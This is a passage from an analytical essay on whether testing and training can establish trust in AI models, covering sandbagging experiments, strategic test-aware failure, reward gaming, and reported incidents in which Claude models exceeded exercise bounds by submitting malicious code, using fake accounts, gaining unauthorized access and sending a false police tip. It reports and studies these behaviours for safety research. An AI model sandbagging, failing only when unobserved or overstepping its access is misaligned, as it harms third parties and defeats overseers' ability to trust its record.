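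Fine-tuning can also fail. Le and colleagues built a model that was harder to unlock by adding a second layer of training that disrupted its internal processing whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, although the model still did nearly as well as the original when given the password. Nobody knows whether sandbagging that arose on its own would be more like the eleven easy cases or the hard one. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

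### Experiments without good examples

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that bears most directly on Carlsmith's stronger hypothesis. The researchers trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 to hold back on certain tasks. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without showing the models any. Some of the models recovered, but others stayed near their lowered level throughout, even though they could do the tasks and the developers could check the answers.

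Training on correct examples quickly restored these models' ability. On biology questions, one model's accuracy rose from 80% to 98% in ten training steps, matching what the original model had reached through reinforcement learning. On coding problems, full recovery took about 100 steps. The coding examples came from a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers kept only its good solutions. A developer may therefore be able to use a teacher less capable than the student, as long as the teacher sometimes succeeds and the developer can identify its good solutions.

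*Exploration Hacking* is evidence that the stronger hypothesis has exceptions, but not evidence that they are common. The researchers had taught these models to hold back, and a model that started holding back on its own might do so less consistently.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied a more difficult case, in which most of the available examples are wrong. The task was to find security flaws in code. Their models reported the easy flaws and withheld the hard ones. A weaker model, standing in for the human overseer, found only about 8% of the hard flaws. The researchers then trained each model for two steps on the weaker model's answers to hard problems.

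| Model | Hard flaws reported before training | After two steps on the weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no reason to hold back | 71.2% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 61.4% |
| Instructed to withhold hard flaws | 0% | 32.0% |
| Built to be difficult to elicit | 0% | 7.8% |

The password-locked model recovered about 86% of the original model's performance after training on answers from a teacher that was nearly always wrong. It can hardly have learned to find flaws from those answers, so the training probably just disrupted its habit of withholding the flaws it found. The model built to be difficult was still withholding them after this much training, but stopped after a little more.

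The first row is less encouraging, because the same two steps cut the honest model's results by two-thirds, presumably because it began to imitate its teacher. So a developer who doesn't know whether her model is holding back can't treat this training as a harmless precaution, as she more or less can with training on correct examples. She could keep the versions from before and after training and use whichever found more real flaws, but she still wouldn't know how many flaws both had missed, which is a problem with the check rather than the training.

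### A pass mark and a score

These experiments mostly measure whether a model gets the answer right. Much useful work can be done better or worse, and for such work the result of training depends on whether the developer rewards the model for passing or for doing better.

Suppose a model can write a program that runs in ten seconds or one that runs in one second. It writes the slow one 90% of the time, and the tests accept any program that finishes within 15 seconds. If the reward is 1 for passing, both programs get 1 and the average reward is also 1. The term $r(y)-J$ is then zero for both, so training doesn't change the model. If the reward is instead 15 minus the running time in seconds, the slow program gets 5, the fast one gets 14, and the average is 5.9. The push toward the fast program is $0.1\times(14-5.9)=0.81$, so the model will write it more and more often.

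A pass mark therefore draws out only enough effort to pass. Olszewski and Peski's decision maker had this problem with the expert who could meet her standard by studying slightly more than one day in five. The developer can tighten the mark to five seconds, then two, but she has to guess how much better the model could do. If she uses a score instead, she doesn't need to know the model's limit, because every improvement earns a higher reward.

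Scores can also help with answers that the model rarely tries. If it wrote the one-second program only once in a million attempts, the push toward it would be about 90,000 times weaker. But the model may sometimes write a program that takes nine seconds, and once training has made that common, it may sometimes write one that takes eight. Each improvement makes the next one more likely. A secret phrase can't be learned gradually like this, because a guess is either right or wrong. Scores also don't help if the model writes the same ten-second program every time, because there is no better attempt to reward.

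The score also has to measure what the model is holding back. A calibration score works like a pass mark for the informed broker, because his 50% forecasts are already perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, those forecasts earn 0.25, while honest forecasts of 80% and 20% earn 0.16. Training him to lower his Brier score would push him toward telling his client which days were good.

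An open-ended score rewards every improvement in the number, including those that come from gaming it, so cheating can keep earning reward after the point where a model would have passed a simple test. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3, which sided with its grader more strongly late in training, suggest that this is a real problem. A developer with an exact measure, such as the running time of a program she knows is correct, can safely push the model much harder than one who relies on a grader's opinion.

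### Evidence that would settle the question

Most of the experiments either supply correct examples or use tasks where they are easy to get. Carlsmith's stronger hypothesis is about tasks that people can check but not do. To test it, researchers could take a very capable model and make one copy that holds back and one that doesn't. Both copies would get the same reinforcement learning on problems that no person or weaker model had solved, such as making already fast programs faster, with running time as the score. The improvement in the copy that doesn't hold back would indicate how much of the other copy's improvement was new learning rather than recovered ability, which the password experiments can't always separate.

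If the reluctant copy caught up, and still did so when a separate team chose how it held back, developers would have good reason to trust training on work of that kind. If it caught up only after seeing solutions to easier problems, Hubinger's combined method would be the one to use. If it didn't catch up even then, the quality of a model's hardest work would depend partly on its aims, however well people could check the results.

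The most valuable version of this experiment would use a model that holds back because of its own aims, but Le and colleagues note that nobody has tested their methods on that kind of sandbagging. It would also be the hardest version to run, because there would be no password to reveal what the model can do. If its score stopped rising, the developer couldn't tell from the score whether the model had reached its limit or was still holding back.

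## Can a good record rule out a rare and large loss?

A model that works hard on every task can still do more damage on one of them than all its other work was worth. The guarantees for people who follow calibrated forecasts, or who hire an expert they can dismiss, don't help much because they concern averages over many losses of limited size. One terrible day in 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.0001 if daily losses are capped at 1, but by a full point if that day's loss is 10,000. Dismissing the expert afterward doesn't recover the loss.

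The bounds on regret grow in proportion to the stakes. Perdomo and Recht's limit of 0.1 a day after 800 days is for squared errors between 0 and 1. If the stakes are 1,000 times higher, the limit is 100 a day. Foster and Vohra add that calibration guarantees only that, at some distant date, the forecasts will match the outcomes up to then. A stronger property, called merging, would guarantee that they match the outcomes still to come.

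### Fund managers who hide a chance of ruin

Investors have this problem with fund managers. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that managers with no skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior results and collect a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled managers.

Suppose a manager's strategy gains 10% in a year with probability 10/11 and loses everything with probability 1/11. A dollar invested is worth $\tfrac{10}{11}\times 1.10=1$ dollar on average after a year, so the expected return is zero. But the chance of five good years in a row is $(10/11)^5$, or about 62%. An investor would then see a fund that has grown by 61% and never had a bad year.

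The manager doesn't need to know anything about markets to arrange this. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), an imaginary manager named Oz starts with $100 million. He sells about 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens that year, such as a large rise in the stock market. Buyers pay him $100,000 for each contract, its average value. He keeps all the money in government bonds yielding 4%, so he can always pay. Nine times out of ten he owes nothing, and the fund is up 15.5%. Otherwise the buyers take $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over five years, and the fund has a 59% chance of closing without a crash.

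The same trick can imitate any skilled manager. If she multiplies the benchmark return by $x_t$ in year $t$, an unskilled manager can copy her whole record over $T$ years with probability

$$\frac{1}{x_1x_2\cdots x_T}.$$

Each year the manager places a fair bet that either multiplies the fund by $x_t$ or wipes it out. He has a 74% chance of winning all ten bets needed to match the record of someone who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years.

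More frequent reports don't help the investor. The manager can spread a 10% annual gain over 365 daily bets, each of which nearly always succeeds, and his chance of finishing the year without a loss is still 10/11. So 1,825 good days in a row are no stronger evidence than five good years.

Penalties don't separate skilled managers from unskilled ones either. Suppose the benchmark return is zero and a manager must deposit $1, which he forfeits if the fund fails within five years. An unskilled manager has a 62% chance of collecting his fee and a 38% chance of losing the deposit, so if he doesn't mind risk, he will take the job for any fee above 61 cents. A skilled manager never loses the deposit, but she could have made 61 cents by investing that dollar herself, so she also needs a fee above 61 cents. Any contract that keeps out an unskilled manager who doesn't mind risk therefore keeps her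 out too.

According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, postponing bonuses or taking them back after a loss won't eliminate the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. Anyone who could see Oz's contracts would know at once that he would owe $111 million if the market rose. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* looks for contracts that would remove a manager's reason to take such bets.

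Real funds seem to carry risks of this kind. In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) find that a simple strategy of selling insurance against falls in the stock market closely matches the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices. The funds beat safe investments by more than 6% a year between 1996 and 2010, yet many investors did not earn enough to compensate them for the risk. A manager who sincerely believes in his own skill can run the same strategy and lose his investors just as much, so this doesn't mean that the managers set out to deceive anyone.

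### What a thousand clean outputs prove

An AI developer usually has a much longer record than five years of returns. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 faultless outputs, and each had the same independent chance $p$ of being a serious failure. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

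Whether a failure rate of 0.3% is low enough depends on how large a loss each failure causes. If each good output has a value of $b$ and each failure causes a loss of $C$, the model is worth using on average as long as $(1-p)b$ is greater than $pC$, where $p$ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.3%, $C$ must be less than about 332 times $b$.

| Clean outputs in a row | Highest failure rate consistent with them | Largest loss they justify risking, in multiples of the benefit of one use |
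|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 330,000 |

In the longer records, the last column is always about a third of the first, so a long clean record justifies risking roughly a third of what the model has earned so far. Drafting routine code falls well within that limit, because a bad failure might waste a day. Work that could destroy a company's data far exceeds it, unless the model has already earned the company several times what the data are worth.

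The developer can rule out less if her check misses some failures. If it catches only half, 1,000 outputs that look clean are consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%. She can also rule out less if the outputs resemble each other. She may learn little more from ten versions of each of 100 tasks than from one version of each, and 100 clean outputs can't rule out a failure rate of 3%.

### A model that can choose when to fail

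The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption will break down as models get better at understanding their situation and planning around it. A model can behave differently in tests without having real intentions. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. In another case, researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from reproducing quickly, so they measured the organisms' reproduction in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly only in those episodes.

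In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it writes no insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model always wrote insecure code 1% of the time, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

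Suppose instead that a misaligned model chooses its failure rate $p$. It wants to write as much insecure code as possible after release, and gains nothing if the company doesn't release it. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to use the same rate for both, so it chooses $p$ to maximize

$$(1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,p .$$

The best choice is 1/1,001, which gives the model a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs. After a clean record, the company should still think there is about a 27% chance that the model is misaligned.

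A failure rate of 0.1% is within the 0.3% limit from the clean record, so the earlier calculation still holds. With 10,000 tests, the model's best rate would drop to about 0.01%, or one insecure program in 10,000 uses. Testing is therefore quite effective if the model can't recognize a test and all failures do about the same amount of harm.

Testing is less effective against a model that needs only one failure to achieve its goal. Such a model would choose the failure rate that gave it the best chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in 10,000 uses. With 1,000 tests, the best rate is about 0.024%. The model then has a 79% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 91% chance of failing later, so its overall chance of success is 72%. To bring this below 4%, the company would need 100,000 tests, or ten for every real use.

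Testing may not work at all if some real tasks contain a sign that no test could contain. Suppose one real task in 100 involves something the company can't fake, such as a live payment that the model can confirm. The model's best plan is to write insecure code only when it sees this sign. It will then fail 100 times in 10,000 uses, which is more than three times the limit, but the company will see a clean record whether it runs 1,000 tests or a million. If the signs appear only in tests instead, the model will be more likely to write insecure code when it sees none, so the company may catch it in a test that lacks a sign.

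Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers from such simple models, and they discuss several replies to their argument. Some people would wait for stronger evidence that models scheme before spending much effort on the problem. But developers may not notice scheming when it begins, and defenses take time to build. Others expect developers to be able to make tests that look exactly like real use, or to detect scheming by studying a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues consider this a guess about future methods, and add that a model might learn to fool internal inspection too, though that may be harder. Other critics say that tests will be useless for very advanced AI and that improving them creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

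Realistic tests seem achievable for narrow jobs, because a developer can save real tasks and replay them later with all their original details. This is much harder for an agent that works on live systems, because once it does something different from the original run, the developer has to invent the systems' response.

### Harm outside the checked output

The failures discussed so far have been bad outputs, such as an insecure program. An agent can also do harm while producing an output that passes, like the one that deleted another team's file to free up space.

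A more serious case came from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

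*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A tester who only asked the model about such cases would therefore have had a much better opinion of it than one who watched what it did.

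Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models' better record is weak evidence of how they would behave when they don't think they are being tested.

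Anthropic had already found similar behavior in its own evaluations. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

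Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while the institute saw nine incidents in 43 runs. The rates differ so much partly because the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts. To learn how a model behaves when it can do harm, a developer should count only the occasions when it could. There will usually be far fewer of those, so a clean record on them will justify taking only a much smaller risk.

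In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed less serious cases on real websites, some run by federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable".

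None of these cases is good evidence that models wait for a chance to fail. In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, never hid what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents look more like an agent pursuing its task without enough regard for anyone else. This is still a problem for a user who judges models by their outputs, because the people harmed may be strangers her check doesn't cover.

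Developers can watch and limit what the model does as well as check what it produces, much as investors can ask to see a fund's positions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

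### Why METR thought the risk was low

A developer might still argue that the evidence as a whole makes a disaster unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues this about misalignment. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere would very likely have been noticed. The last claim rests partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so the report relies more on a low estimate of its expected harm and on monitoring and other safeguards. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

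Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

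Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If METR is right, the best reason to expect no catastrophe in July 2026 was that the models could do only limited damage, and their good behavior and record added little to that assurance. This reason gets weaker as models become more capable. METR drew on much more private data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and also found the catastrophic risk low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving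 rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure, which is a problem for a developer who needs to know a model's limits in order to rely on them.

### How often, and how bad

The developer needs to estimate how often the model will fail when it has the chance and how large a loss the worst failure could cause. Researchers could improve the first estimate by training a model to fail only when it sees a rare sign that it is in real use, then asking a separate team to find the fault without knowing the sign. The team could use tests, replays of real tasks and inspection of the model's internal workings. If such teams usually succeeded, a clean record from the same methods would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

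A similar experiment could help explain why newer Claude models did better in the institute's scenario. Researchers could alter a model's internal signals to make it less likely to think it is in a test, and check that the change didn't otherwise affect its behavior. If the model still rarely attacked, training would explain most of the improvement. If its attack rate rose toward that of Mythos 5, the improvement would mostly be due to awareness of the test.

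To estimate the worst loss, a company could give a separate team the same access as the model, in a copy of the company's systems, and ask the team to do as much damage as possible. Suppose the model has saved the company $10 on each of 300,000 tasks, or $3 million, and the worst damage the team can do would cost $200,000. If the model did that much damage on its next task, the company would still be $2.8 million ahead, whatever the model's motives, provided somebody noticed and stopped using the model. If the team finds a way to do $50 million of damage, the company would need about 15 million tasks without a failure to justify the risk, even if failures happened only by chance. It would do better to remove the access that makes the damage possible.

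## Can the work that matters most be checked?

Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough harm. If they are right, developers will need other grounds for trusting more capable models. Many hope to find those grounds by having current models do alignment research and judge whether the next model is safe.

This work is the hardest case for the fourth premise, that people can check enough of what matters. If a model whose alignment is in doubt has to do the work, and nobody can tell whether the result is right, the argument from usefulness fails on the task where developers need it most.

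Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a careful case for optimism. He worries that once AI speeds up AI development, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up. His goal is a model that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a model wouldn't have to be superintelligent, and people could go on reviewing its work.

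### Research that experiments can test

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a chosen figure improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways |
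| "Conceptual research" | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

These categories depend on how people can test a result, not on how much thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science, where experiments correct their ideas and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is right. Much alignment research is of this kind, and in some ways it is easier than biology or physics. Researchers can quickly run the same model thousands of times, look inside it, change it and run it again. People have a much weaker record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future, where experts disagree for generations.

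Experiments from 2026 support the optimistic part of this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to train a model more capable than themselves. The agents tried to raise a single score, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

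$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}} .$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. The score is 0.75 if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, though the second-best lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it produced no significant improvement.

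In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader trial in which Claude worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the relevant benchmarks. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

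So a weaker model can already improve the measured alignment of a stronger one. But people chose the measures, and the value of the results depends on how well they chose. Anthropic notes that its tests are stand-ins for real misbehavior, that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Wen and colleagues also had to disqualify several ways of gaming their score that they had not predicted. They expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

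### How testable research could help with the rest

Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will eventually also require a lot of conceptual research. He proposes automating the testable work first, then using a large amount of that automated work to find better ways of judging the rest.

Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory, would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. If some way of working with the model reliably got them to the right answers, it might also help people judge alignment research they couldn't judge on their own. Researchers could run similar tests with philosophical arguments in which they had planted subtle mistakes, or with forecasts of events that happened after the model's training data ended.

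People can also judge work by the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and the reviews it went through. For a model, the equivalent is evidence about how it behaves when tasks get harder. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. The result gives them some evidence about how the model will do on the third.

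Carlsmith adds that companies will want to solve many of these evaluation problems anyway, because they want AI to do biology and other sciences. This reassures him somewhat, but he notes that the solutions may come too late and that mistakes in other work often do less harm. If flattery or reward hacking spoils an attempt to build a more capable model, the developers can try again, but they may not be able to after a mistake about whether a model is safe.

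His optimism depends on people finding adequate ways to evaluate the research, especially the part they can't test by experiment or formal proof, and putting in enough time, computing power and staff. It also depends on their dealing with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. A scheming model could sabotage its research, withhold its best ideas or behave misleadingly in the tests of how it handles harder tasks. Reviewers would need higher standards for such a model, because a review process that catches an employee's honest mistakes may still miss bugs he has hidden on purpose.

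Carlsmith sees three ways to meet the condition on scheming. The earliest models good enough for this research may not scheme, or developers may learn to detect and prevent scheming. If neither happens, developers could try to get safe research from scheming models by using strong checks, training against sandbagging and strict limits on access. He says this last option "should scare us" and should be temporary if anyone tries it at all. He considers it more promising for research that people can check by experiment or proof than for conceptual work.

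He also concedes that the case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He hopes people can do this for the first automated researchers without needing major new ideas.

### Why the final judgment is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on this last step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They call its product an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. In the plan they examine, each generation of models helps produce the assessment for the next. Developers need the estimate to be calibrated as well as reassuring.

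Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, though it may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, people's judgment is also systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century, for instance, widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and a new theory made them give up the idea.

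Physicists had decades to correct their mistake about the aether, but developers may not get to correct a wrong safety assessment, because they might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous model. A long record of assessments would help, but there won't be one. Suppose six generations of models have come out and none has caused a catastrophe. By the calculation used earlier for clean outputs, this rules out only failure rates above about 39% per generation, and the seventh model will be more capable than the first six.

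Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they have no secret plan to undermine the research. The agents may still sometimes cheat on a task, as current models do. The problem can still arise under this assumption, so making sure that no model is scheming would not solve it.

Errors in individual studies, which Bowkis and colleagues call output-level failures, can make the assessment wrong. Human researchers make errors too, but an AI's may be harder to spot. A model may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. The AI may also use arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

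Another reason is that developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 100 studies contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. If training eliminates every kind of error the reviewers caught, the next 100 studies will contain about one obvious error and nine subtle ones.

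| | Errors in 100 studies | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| After training | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

The research has improved, but much less than it appears. The number of errors that reviewers catch has fallen by 82%, while the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. The training has the same effect as gaming the review, though nobody in the example is trying to deceive the reviewers.

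Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this problem, but they don't measure its size. Some features of AI research should make errors easier to find. Agents can keep a full log of everything they tried, including the failures that human researchers rarely publish, and other people can rerun the whole project. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But they were working on a crisp problem, and they expect that if developers reward only results, agents will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

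### Ten studies that share a flaw

An assessment can also fail even when every study in it is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. It happens when people combine uncertain results as if the uncertainties were independent.

Suppose ten studies each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten. A reader who checks the studies one at a time can't tell these cases apart, because each study has a 90% chance of being right in both.

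Most real evidence falls somewhere between these extremes. Let $s$ be the chance of a flaw that ruins every study, and let $q$ be the chance that a study is wrong for reasons of its own when there is no such flaw. With $n$ studies, the chance that all are wrong is

$$s+(1-s)\,q^n .$$

If $s$ is 1% and $q$ is about 9%, each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is now about 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for independent studies. Adding 90 studies with the same weakness would leave it at 1%. More research helps only if it tests the shared assumption or avoids it.

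Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI because copies of a model have the same training and internal numbers. In their example, ten papers by the same model all rely on one theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. Some of these connections are easy to notice, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone.

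Real safety assessments also combine evidence that may not be independent. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. If models recognize tests more often than the company believes, several of these grounds would probably weaken together. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. This may turn up mistakes, but Claude is related to the models under review, so its agreement is less reassuring than an outsider's.

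In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of a "very low" risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The review is evidence that outsiders can find gaps in a safety argument, at least while people write most of it. It didn't show that the risk was high, and no quick experiment could have settled whether it was.

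### Attempts to improve the judges

Researchers have several ideas for helping people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In debate, one of the best known, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The person may be able to judge the one step the debaters disagree on even if she couldn't have judged the whole argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong about four times in ten. On related subtopics, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the judges were weaker AI models, debate sometimes made them more accurate and sometimes less.

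*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to decide which answers to reward in training. It cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. But success rates fell in every game as the overseen system got stronger, and developers will want the most help with their strongest models.

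Debate also doesn't solve the problem of the ten studies. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods break a hard question into easier ones and assume that combining the answers is simple. This works when the answers are steps in a deduction. When they are probabilities that depend on one another, a judge can get each one right and still reach the wrong overall answer.

Models may also become good judges themselves. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models reason about questions that have no practical empirical test. The largest part of the index compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, with human experts' ratings. Another part checks whether models contradict themselves, for instance by giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The best model, Claude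 Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91, and scores have risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024.

If this continues, models may soon judge such arguments about as well as the experts do. Expert-level judgment would then be easy to get in large amounts, which could help a great deal with the volume of AI research. It wouldn't correct the experts' own errors, because their ratings are the standard. One researcher rated nearly every argument, although Cooper and colleagues found high agreement on the arguments that others also rated. A consistency check doesn't need an expert, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

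Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's coauthors, still thinks automated alignment research is worth attempting. In 2026 he helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to invest heavily in it. Its founders want to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. If it has a 10% chance of passing each, it has a 1% chance of passing both, provided the checks don't miss the same things. The founders acknowledge that their proofs will be about simplified versions of real models, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt. They expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch and are not confident that automation will work in time.

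### What would settle the disagreement

Carlsmith and Bowkis's group agree that people can check many of the experiments and that the final assessment takes judgment. On the evidence so far, the fourth premise holds for a large part of alignment research but not for the decision about whether a model is safe. Carlsmith hopes that success with the research will lead to success with the decision. Bowkis's group replies that nobody can measure whether a model's skill has carried over to a task without being able to tell good work on that task from bad. For example, a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests may learn nothing about the aspects of honesty those tests miss.

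Both sides propose to find out in much the same way, by using questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, or research projects that people finished after a model's training data ended. They also suggest having one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

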